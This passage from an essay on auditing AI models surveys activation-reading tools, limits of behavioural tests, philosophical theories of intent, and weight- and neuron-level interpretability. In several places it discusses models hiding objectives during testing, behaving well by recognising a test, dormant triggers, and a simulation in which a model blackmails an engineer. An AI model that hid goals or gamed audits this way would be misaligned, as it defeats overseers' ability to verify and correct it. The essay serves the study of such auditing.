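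Running a model can also reveal information that is stored in its weights but absent from the auditor's prompts. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) studied models that hint at a secret word but never state it. They collected activations from conversations that did not mention the word, gave those activations to a second language model and asked it for the word. It answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

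Translations of activations can be wrong, though. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that their tool sometimes invents details of a conversation. An auditor can catch those errors by checking the conversation, but can't check a claim about the model's beliefs that way. Intervening on the model is a partial substitute. When Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to be planning to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers edited the translation to refer to a mouse, converted the edit back into activations and added it to the running model. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

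This position also has a practical advantage, since auditors can already run the largest models, whereas Kabra and colleagues worked with networks of about 2,000 weights. The Google DeepMind interpretability team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and add complexity only when those fail. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their automated investigator did best with black-box tools.

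### What tests of behaviour cannot establish

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that even the best-designed behavioural tests cannot verify some safety claims. A model that hides an objective during testing can leave exactly the same record as a model that never had it, and running more tests of the same kind does not distinguish the two.

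Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient for showing that a model has some capability, since one success is enough, and for putting limits on bias. They object to using tests as proof that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive people. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when independent people cannot reproduce the check or the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the conclusion.

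One objection is that regulators already accept similar evidence for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand comparatively well how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the products' operating conditions, while frontier AI has no comparable limits yet.

Seth and Sankarapu would combine behavioral tests with evidence from inside the model, and they think interpretability is too immature to close the gap by itself. Suppose a developer claims that a model reliably refuses to help people make biological weapons. Besides refusal rates, the developer would supply a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether it should refuse a prompt. The developer would also disable parts of the computation to see which ones the refusals depend on, and compare the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier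 would repeat these experiments in a secure computing environment, so the weights would stay confidential. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller versions of the disabling experiments are already feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

This evidence would make it harder for a model to pass by recognising a test, because its activations might reveal that recognition, as they seemed to in the blackmail simulation. But the verifier still has to run the model on chosen inputs, so it could miss a trigger that none of them activates. Suppose the loan network had another hidden unit that computed ReLU(postcode − 4), with an outgoing weight of 10. The network would approve everyone with a postcode score of 5, even an applicant with no income and a debt of 10. In tests with scores of 4 or below, the unit would output 0 and the network's decisions would be the same as without it,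 but anyone who read the weights would see the extra unit immediately.

Evidence from inside a model can also persuade people more than it should. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want regulators to verify a model's internal alignment as well as its behaviour. But they warn of "explanation theater", in which compelling stories about a model fail under scrutiny. An auditor could base such a story on weights as easily as on activations.

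The approaches also differ in what they require. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of a model that links images with text, points out that activation-based methods need large datasets to run through the model, while reading weights needs none. But an auditor needs a copy of the weights to read them, while anyone who can send prompts to a model can test its behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu judge that the access developers voluntarily gave outside evaluators in 2024 and 2025 was overwhelmingly behavioural.

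| Approach | What an audit must inspect | What it can miss | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The behaviour document, annotations or declared rules | Anything the model learned that nobody wrote down, such as the use of a postcode | The document, plus a map of the model's parts if it has annotations |
| Weights | The weights and architecture | What the inputs stand for, how often each occurs, and any purpose that present methods cannot extract | A full copy of the weights, but no test data |
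| Running model, outputs only | Responses to chosen inputs | Triggers nobody tries, and good behaviour that depends on recognising a test | Permission to send inputs and read outputs |
| Running model, with activations | Internal values during chosen runs, and the effects of altering them | Triggers that stay dormant in those runs, and errors in translating the activations | The ability to run the model and to read and change its internal values |

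## Whether intent can be read from a physical description of a system

Even a model's weights, its activations for every input and a full record of its training may not determine what the model aims at. Philosophers have long asked whether the physical facts about a person determine what that person intends. Their answers matter to auditors because, if a complete description of a system can leave its intent open, better tools for reading weights won't be enough.

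### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers argues that an auditor needs to recover more than a model's concepts. Concepts such as "bridge" and "large" combine into propositions, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is large", which are true or false. A system can take different attitudes to the same proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or giving it a probability of 0.25.

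An auditor who finds only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active can't tell whether the model represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition may not be enough, because the model could hold it as a belief or as a goal. Suppose a model represents that banks often refuse loans to members of some demographic group. This may be accurate and harmless as a belief, but a model that has it as a goal should not be involved in loan decisions.

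Existing methods recover concepts and beliefs more easily than goals. Chalmers discusses a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers built a probe that could tell from the network's activations whether a black tile was on a particular square. When they changed the activations to indicate a white tile, the network's moves became better suited to a board with a white tile there. To train the probe, they had to know where the tiles were. An auditor looking for a goal usually does not have this kind of known answer, except in test models where researchers planted the goal. Another group found a feature inside Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters people. Chalmers notes that the published results do not make clear whether this feature is a concept of flattery, a character trait or an explicit goal of flattering.

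Attitudes also differ in whether they are active. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, which philosophers call a dispositional belief. When the person wakes up and thinks that Paris is the capital, that judgement is occurrent. Chalmers locates a network's dispositional attitudes in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. A network could therefore have a dispositional goal in its weights that never becomes active during a conversation.

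Chalmers proposes thought logging that would mainly record occurrent attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move will win (with probability 0.8), the new goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log is impossible, since anyone who believes it is raining arguably also believes "it is raining or q" for every proposition q. Chalmers would like the log to include the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it, and expects the research to take decades.

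None of this requires AI systems to have minds. In a loose sense, even a thermostat can represent that a room is at 60 degrees and aim at 70. Chalmers suggests that researchers can use this loose sense to avoid arguments about machine minds. It is close to Shah and colleagues' minimal definition of a goal.

### Solving for belief and desire

Thought logging is a version of a problem that the philosopher Donald Davidson named "radical interpretation" in 1973. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the version closest to reading weights. He supposes that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including what every particle in him is doing, his whole physical history and what would have happened if things had been different. The problem is to work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

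Lewis was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not proposing a practical method. Lewis assumed that two Karls who were alike in all these physical respects could not differ in their beliefs or desires. Those physical respects include much more than the equivalent of weights, so the assumption does not show that an auditor could read intent from weights alone. For a neural network, Chalmers would start from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus any relevant facts about its environment.

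In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) called the original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic" because Karl is not a unique being. If facts about others of Karl's kind also matter, the weights of a single model may be too narrow a starting point. An auditor would then have to decide which other models count as the same kind.

Davidson's interpreter has much less evidence, mostly what people do and say in particular circumstances. Davidson explains in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that this evidence can't include detailed information about a speaker's beliefs and intentions, so the interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives the example of someone who calls emeralds "blue". This person might use "blue" to mean green and be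 right about emeralds, or use it to mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson thought that no fact about the world settles which interpretation is correct, and that this is no more worrying than being able to measure temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Beliefs and desires trade off in the same way. The loan network with the postcode score could be interpreted as wanting to favour rich neighbourhoods, or as wanting only repayment and believing that people there repay more often. The comparison with temperature scales is less reassuring here, because a regulator would have good reason to treat the two cases differently.

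Lewis proposes six constraints to narrow the options. The principle of charity is that we should ascribe to Karl the beliefs and desires we would have had in his place, given his evidence and training. The rationalisation principle is that these beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Two more constraints require that he generally try to speak truthfully and that what he is disposed to say normally reveal what he believes. The last two require that our account of his language be reasonably simple and that his attitudes be the same whether we describe them in his language or ours.

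These constraints are plausible for Karl because he is a person, but several of them are risky in an alignment audit. Charity about desires assumes that a model wants roughly what we would want, but the audit is supposed to find out whether it does. Lewis also makes an exception for people with a special reason for deception or secrecy, and a model with a hidden objective may well fall under that exception. The rationalisation principle is safer, but it fits both interpretations of the postcode score.

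Lewis accepts that some indeterminacy will remain where no interpretation fits perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief, but denies that two quite different sets of beliefs and desires could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If someone proved that they could, Lewis would conclude that we had not found all the constraints. Lewis calls this a "credo", and it is more a statement of faith than an argument.

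### Separating goals from mistakes

A mathematical result makes the problem more precise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer can work out what people want from what they do, given that people often act irrationally. They describe an agent by its policy π, which gives its action in every situation. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if

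p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent for longer can't help. They show that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. They prove this in one line, by choosing a planner that produces the given policy whatever the reward is.

The loan network shows how this works. Suppose it has only three applicants. Applicant A has an income of 5, a debt of 3 and a postcode score of 0. Applicant B has an income of 4, a debt of 5 and a postcode score of 5. Applicant C has an income of 3, a debt of 5 and a postcode score of 0. The network approves A and B and refuses C, although the declared rule would refuse B as well. At least five explanations fit:

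| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the declared rule, with a bias | 1 for approving A, refusing B or refusing C; 0 for any other decision | Picks the higher reward, but picks the lower one if the postcode score is 5 |
| Wants the opposite of the declared rule | −1 for approving A, refusing B or refusing C; 0 for any other decision | Picks the lower reward, but picks the higher one if the postcode score is 5 |
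| Perfectly rational | 1 for approving A, approving B or refusing C; 0 for any other decision | Always picks the higher reward |
| Perfectly irrational | −1 for approving A, approving B or refusing C; 0 for any other decision | Always picks the lower reward |
| Wants nothing | 0 for every decision | Ignores the reward, approves A and B, and refuses C |

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that this doesn't settle what an agent wants. If a program produces a planner and reward that fit, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy in one more step, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few lines of code can turn the policy into the "perfectly rational", "perfectly irrational"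 or "wants nothing" explanation, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing an agent's preferences takes little more than two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish what an agent wants from its exact opposite.

They also argue that the true explanation of a person is probably more complicated than these degenerate ones, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The rest depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is a single character.

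This ambiguity is worse than the one in CoinRun. There, researchers could distinguish "get the coin" from "go right" by moving the coin, because they assumed the agent was reasonably good at pursuing its goal. Without that assumption, an agent that runs past the coin might still want it but be very bad at getting it. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody can learn these from observation alone.

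The theorem starts from behaviour, so it most directly limits what auditors can infer from a model's outputs alone. Weights provide additional evidence. If the postcode score affected the decision only through a set of units that accurately predicted repayment, that would favour the more innocent interpretation. However, an auditor would still need a reason to call one part of the network a prediction and another part a goal. The CoinRun agent's critic was trained to estimate future reward, and it learned to assign high value to the wall. Evidence from inside a model reduces the assumptions auditors need but does not eliminate them.

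A specification could supply the missing assumption. The auditor would treat the documented purpose as the model's reward function and every departure from it as a bias, which selects the first explanation in the table. But the auditor would reach the same verdict about any network, because some planner can always account for the departures. The audit could therefore find mistakes but never an unintended objective.

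### What makes an internal state about something

Theories of content try to explain why an internal state represents cats, say, and not dogs or nothing at all. This question is more basic than the one considered so far, which was how to divide behaviour between beliefs, goals and mistakes. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply several of these theories to large language models and argue that the models satisfy key conditions of each. Even if that is right, the theories differ on which facts an auditor would need.

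On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of mistaking crumpled paper for a cat. If your "cat" state represents whatever causes it, then it represents cats or crumpled paper, and you haven't made a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. In Jerry Fodor's best-known solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to 1987, the state represents only cats if paper can trigger it only because cats do, while cats would trigger it even if paper did not.

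Weights alone are not enough to read intent on any causal theory. They determine which input numbers activate a unit, but not what in the world produces those numbers, so the same six weights could serve a bank or a shop.

Teleological theories appeal to history. They hold that what a state represents depends on its function, which is usually defined as whatever natural selection or a similar process selected it for. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped animals survive. Some versions count learning as a kind of selection, so training might give a network's states their functions.

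The standard test case is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its habitat are often food. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories based on what benefited the frog's ancestors suggest that its visual state represents food. Karen Neander instead argues that this state represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system never responded to nutritional value, so evolution could not have selected it for doing so.

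The same disagreement would arise over CoinRun. On a benefit-based theory, the agent's goal might be the coin, since its reward came from the coin, and running past the coin would be a malfunction. But the agent's choices mostly responded to other features of the level, so on a theory like Neander's the goal might be something like "go right". These theories mainly concern perception, and applying them to goals extends them. Still, the comparison suggests that two auditors with the same complete training records could disagree about the learned objective because they hold different theories of content.

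Davidson's Swampman is the best-known objection to teleological theories. A freak collision of particles creates an exact physical duplicate of Davidson that talks and acts just as he would. Because Swampman has no evolutionary or personal history, a teleological theory implies that he has no beliefs or desires. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a trained model, the theory would imply that the copy has no objective, even though it would respond to every input as the original would, including any input that would lead the original to blackmail an engineer.

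Defenders reply that our intuitions about Swampman may be as unreliable as the intuition that any liquid that looks and tastes like water is water. They also say that history is needed to explain how a state can be wrong rather than just unusual. That may be true, but an auditor trying to prevent harm mostly needs to predict what a model will do, and the two sets of weights are equally dangerous.

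Inferential (or conceptual-role) theories explain what a state represents by how the system uses it. When researchers amplified one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, which is some evidence that the feature represents the bridge. An auditor with the weights could trace all of a state's effects inside the model, so weights alone come closest to being enough under this kind of theory. Chalmers notes that theories based on use often leave several interpretations open, and that philosophers increasingly combine them with causal theories.

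Even a complete account of a state's internal role may not determine what the state refers to. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has a liquid that seems exactly like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. People there use the word "water" just as we do, but they refer to XYZ and we refer to H₂O. For many purposes an auditor could ignore this difference and describe the content as "the clear liquid around here", as Chalmers suggests.

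Daniel Dennett explains beliefs and desires mainly in terms of behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, as we do for planets. We can rely on what it is designed to do, which is usually enough for an alarm clock. Or we can take the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent and working out what it should do given its beliefs and desires. This is often the best way to predict a chess computer. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires just means behaving in ways that the intentional stance usefully predicts. The preference scores that predicted most of the maze agents' choices in Brown and Young's experiments are the sort of evidence this view requires. If two interpretations predict behaviour equally well, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which is correct.

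| Theory | What a state's content depends on | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What causes the state | Weights and surroundings |
| Teleological | What evolution, learning or training selected the state for | Weights, surroundings and training history |
| Inferential | How the system uses the state | Weights, plus surroundings if reference to the outside world matters |
| Intentional stance | Which beliefs and desires best predict behaviour | Behaviour across many situations, which weights can help to predict |

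### From surroundings to specifications

Most of these theories support the premise that weights leave out part of what a model's states mean. The missing part is where the inputs come from, how training went and what people do with the outputs. A specification may omit or misstate all of these, so the premise doesn't show that an auditor should examine the specification instead. The bank's network decides on loans because its inputs are real incomes and debts, and because people get loans when it approves them. This would still be true if someone accidentally filed the shop's documentation with it.

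The designer's intent does matter for some purposes. We say that a computer's trackpad is for moving the cursor because its designers meant it to do that. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* similarly argues that language models' outputs can have meaning and be true or false because of the intentions behind the models' design. If so, a developer's documents could help establish what a model's outputs mean.

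That is different from establishing what the model aims at. A fuel gauge's purpose is to show how much fuel is left, even when its needle is stuck on full, so a driver who trusts the manual's description of the gauge can run out of petrol.

A better reply from supporters of specifications is that a document can shape the model it describes. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, and in deliberative alignment a second model grades answers against OpenAI's written policy. If a model's goals depend partly on what training selected for, and training selected for following the document, then the document is part of the history that gives the model those goals. An auditor who ignored it would leave out relevant evidence.

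How much this reply supports auditing the document depends on how training used it. Training depends on the grades given to answers, which may not match the text. If the grading model misapplied a clause, or gave high marks to answers that merely sounded compliant, then training selected for that instead. Parts of the Model Spec also describe behaviour that OpenAI expects only in future models, so they may have had no effect on current ones. Even if every grade was correct, the model could have learned to write what the grader scores highly instead of learning to follow the policy. To use the document as evidence about a model's history, an auditor would also need the training prompts, answers and grades.

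## What has been recovered by taking weights apart

The case for auditing specifications depends partly on the premise that each meaning in a network involves many weights and each weight contributes to many meanings. Researchers can test this premise by taking trained networks apart and checking whether the pieces make sense.

### Circuits and mixed-up neurons

Early work looked for circuits, small groups of neurons and connecting weights that together do a recognisable job. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described circuits in InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. Small networks with exact tasks also gave clear results. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). During training,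 the network had learned to represent numbers as angles and add them by rotation.

But many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous one, in InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not "a natural unit for human understanding". The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons.

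If that is right, an auditor has to untangle a network before reading it. The usual approach is to train a second model on the network's activations. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to untangle the weights themselves.

### Splitting an array of weights into parts

Consider the version of the loan network that has a third hidden unit, ReLU(postcode − 4), with an outgoing weight of 10. The weights into its hidden units form this array:

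| | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Unit 2 | −1 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Parameter decomposition writes an array W like this one as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

In each part, the list of numbers V_c combines all the inputs into a single number, and U_c determines how much of that number goes to each hidden unit. Mathematicians call such a part a rank-one matrix. Two parts are enough for the loan network:

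- U₁ = (1, −1, 0) and V₁ = (1, −1, 0.3)
- U₂ = (0, 0, 1) and V₂ = (0, 0, 1)

The first part calculates income − debt + 0.3 × postcode, then sends the result to unit 1 and its negative to unit 2. The second part sends the postcode score to unit 3.

For an applicant with a postcode score of 3, unit 3 computes ReLU(3 − 4) = 0, so an auditor could remove the second part or halve it without changing the output. For an applicant with a score of 5, removing it would lower the output by 10. The second part therefore matters only for applicants with the highest score.

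These parts are easy to find by hand because this network is so small. For larger networks, researchers train the parts to meet four requirements. The table shows how the most recent method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), does this.

| Demand | How VPD trains for it |
|---|---|
| The parts add up to the original weights | It adds a remainder for whatever the parts leave out, and penalises large remainders |
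| Each input needs few parts | A separate network estimates each part's importance for each input, from 0 to 1, and training penalises high estimates |
| The output survives removal of the other parts | It removes unimportant parts, wholly or partly and in many combinations, and penalises changes in the output |
| Each part is simple | It allows only rank-one parts, and penalises parts that many inputs need |

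The third demand is stricter than it may appear. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate part for every input in the data, where each part alone gives the right output for its input. One final part makes the sum of all the parts equal the original weights. This decomposition is just a lookup table, so it reveals nothing about how the network works.

The lookup table passes if researchers always remove all the unneeded parts together, but fails if they remove only some, because the remaining ones interfere with the output. The third demand is therefore that the output stay the same whichever unneeded parts are removed.

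### From toy networks to a language model

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version of this approach, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons. But each part took up as much memory as the whole network, and users had to choose in advance how many parts an input would need. APD also tested removing all the unneeded parts together, but not removing only some of them.

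Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the parts much smaller by limiting each one to rank one and a single array. Their method, SPD, trains small networks to estimate the importance g of each part, then multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength. Over many rounds of training, SPD tries many different combinations of removals. It succeeded on the same toy networks as APD and on two harder ones.

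In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD to GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model, using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". One part in the first layer was active only on "Woods". Suppressing it in the original model made "golf" much less likely and had little effect on the basketball sentence. For Bryant, the largest effect came from suppressing two parts, one for the first name and one for the surname.

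The edit removed the link from the athlete to the sport but not the reverse link. When Christensen and Smith asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the model still answered "Tiger Woods". An auditor checking whether a developer had deleted dangerous knowledge would have to test both directions.

VPD followed in April 2026. Random removals can miss a rare combination that changes the output, so VPD also searches for the most damaging combinations during training, which is why its name includes "adversarial".

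### A language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They split 24 arrays into 38,912 parts, but the model used only about 10,000 of them. On average, it needed 205 parts at each position in a text, or about 2% of those in use.

Many of these parts have jobs that are easy to describe. Attention layers move information between positions in a text. In one of these layers, one part is active on the word "it", another on conjunctions such as "and" and "or", and another on the titles and introductions of texts, particularly scientific papers. A pair of parts that makes the model attend to recent words works across several attention heads, the units engineers divide an attention layer into. An auditor who studied one head at a time would therefore see only a piece of the mechanism.

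To measure how readable the parts are, the researchers showed a language model several texts in which a part was important and one in which it was not, and asked it to pick out this "intruder". Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They ran the same test on transcoders, the simpler functions that other researchers fit to a network's activations. Once the researchers ignored importance estimates below 0.1, VPD's parts scored about as well as transcoders trained one layer at a time, and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output.

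So VPD's parts are not much easier to read than the alternatives. Their main advantage is that they seem to depend less on the researchers' choices. A transcoder with more capacity tends to split a broad concept into narrower ones, so the number of concepts it finds depends partly on its size. When the researchers gave VPD between half and four times its usual capacity, it still used 6,500 to 7,000 parts by the stricter count used for this comparison.

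The decomposition is an imperfect copy of the model. With only the parts that had any estimated importance for each input, it predicted text about as well as the original model had after 12% of its training. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts also matter a great deal. A 20-step search for damaging removals changed the model's predictions by only 0.83, measured by KL divergence, but a 320-step search changed them by 40.2.

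### How "princess" leads to "her"

After the words "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this prediction to 150 parts, with two main routes through them.

The first route starts at "princess". Parts in the first layer pick up the word's association with women, and attention in the last layer carries that association forward to the next position. Removing the final part of this route changed the model's top prediction to "his". The second route starts at "lost", processes it as a verb, and makes a pronoun more likely.

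Even here, not every part has a single clear function. One part on the first route is active on women's names and in texts about women, but also in other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones.

The researchers repeated the analysis with "The prince lost", after which the model predicts "his". Of the 150 parts in the first circuit, 95 appeared at the same positions in the second. They also found six parts that were enough to produce "his" for the prince. When they ran the princess sentence with only those six, the model again predicted "his". This suggests that the model defaults to a male pronoun unless something in the text counts against it. An auditor looking for bias would want to know about that default, which a developer would be unlikely to have written in a specification.

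The circuit map is incomplete, though. It shows how strongly one part influences another for a particular sentence, but not the mathematical relationship between them, so nobody could calculate the model's predictions from the map alone. The method for estimating influence also tends to underestimate some effects in attention layers.

### Editing a part by hand

If a description of a part is correct, we should be able to predict what happens when we change the part. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a part that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but little or not at all on other colons. They replaced its U with a list of numbers that makes the letter "o" more likely. The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

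An adapter trained on 947 examples to do the same job as the hand edit had fewer side effects than the edit, both in the text around emoticons and across the whole dataset. An adapter trained on only 10 examples also had fewer side effects than the edit near emoticons, but not across the whole dataset.

The researchers acknowledge that they chose this example because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to emoticons. The edit is good evidence that they understood this part of the model, since it required no examples of the desired behaviour. It does not show that they could edit most other behaviours as easily.

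### What single weights do

Parameter decomposition assumes that individual weights are too entangled to interpret. One way to avoid this problem is to train a network in which most weights are exactly 0, so that each remaining weight serves fewer functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether single weights in such networks have short, accurate descriptions.

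Their procedure sets one weight to 0 and finds where in a collection of texts this changes the model's predictions most. A language model then looks at those places and writes a short Python function to describe when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To test the description, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the function says it matters. They calculate

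recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L_∅ − L₀)

L₀ is the original model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. L_∅ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored only where the description applies. The "inverse" is the same quantity with the weight restored only where the description does not apply.

Suppose the original loss is 2.0000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.0010. Restoring the weight only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.0002, so recovery is 0.8. Restoring it only where the description does not apply lowers the loss to 2.0009, so the inverse is 0.1. A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75 and the inverse is at most 0.25. The description must also apply to no more than half of the text, since "this weight always matters" would otherwise pass with a perfect recovery score.

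Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled non-zero weights from four small models. They scored each weight's description on the text the language model had seen and on new text, then repeated the test on ten more samples. The strictest measure counts only weights that reliably passed across those ten samples.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten samples |
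|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models, but under the strictest test the shares were 15% and 9.6%. Among the weights with the largest effects, the share was about a quarter. These percentages exclude weights that are exactly 0, which make up about 98 or 99% of the sparse models and need no explanation.

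The last column matters most for ordinary "dense" models, because removing one of their weights usually has such a small effect that random differences between texts can make a description look accurate. In Pythia-70m, only 47% of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between weights, compared with 85 to 90% in the sparse models. An auditor who tested the descriptions only once would have greatly overestimated how many of the dense models' weights were readable.

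The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four networks stayed the same. The rates are therefore better evidence of which networks are easier to read than of exactly how much of each is readable.

One neuron in the Python model is active on numbers. Its nine non-zero incoming weights have separate descriptions, several of which concern numbers with one, two or three digits. A label such as "detects numbers" would omit this detail.

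For most existing models, though, these results support the premise that their weights are tangled. Single weights in dense networks rarely have a short, accurate description, and companies would have to train their models differently to get the benefits of sparsity.

### Are ordinary neurons readable?

A neuron is a larger unit than a weight, and several researchers argued in 2026 that the field had given up on neurons too early. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which are separate models that researchers train to split activations into simpler concepts.

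In October, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "neuron poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

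Cammarata thinks that much of what looked like superposition is a neuron extending its original function to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think that it mixed unrelated things. Similarly, the famous neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

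The essay also offers a more ordinary explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1. When researchers first studied the network, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata says the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes, and calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits of Qwen preliminary. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, since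 knowing the main job of each neuron is much easier than knowing how billions of connections produce a particular answer.

In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published more systematic evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, on Anthropic's alignment blog. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

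Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. This supports half of the premise, because one meaning involves many weights. But most of the neurons involved in a fact represented related concepts, so knowledge can be spread across a network and still be readable.

Even if individual neurons were readable, large models would still take a long time to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. In one model, keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons for each piece of text raised the loss by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the blogger inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family,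 the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so explaining one prediction would involve far more neurons in the largest model.

If most neurons are readable, parameter decomposition may be less necessary for the layers that contain them. It could still be useful for attention layers, where Bushnaq and colleagues found mechanisms spread across several heads.

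### Several explanations for one network

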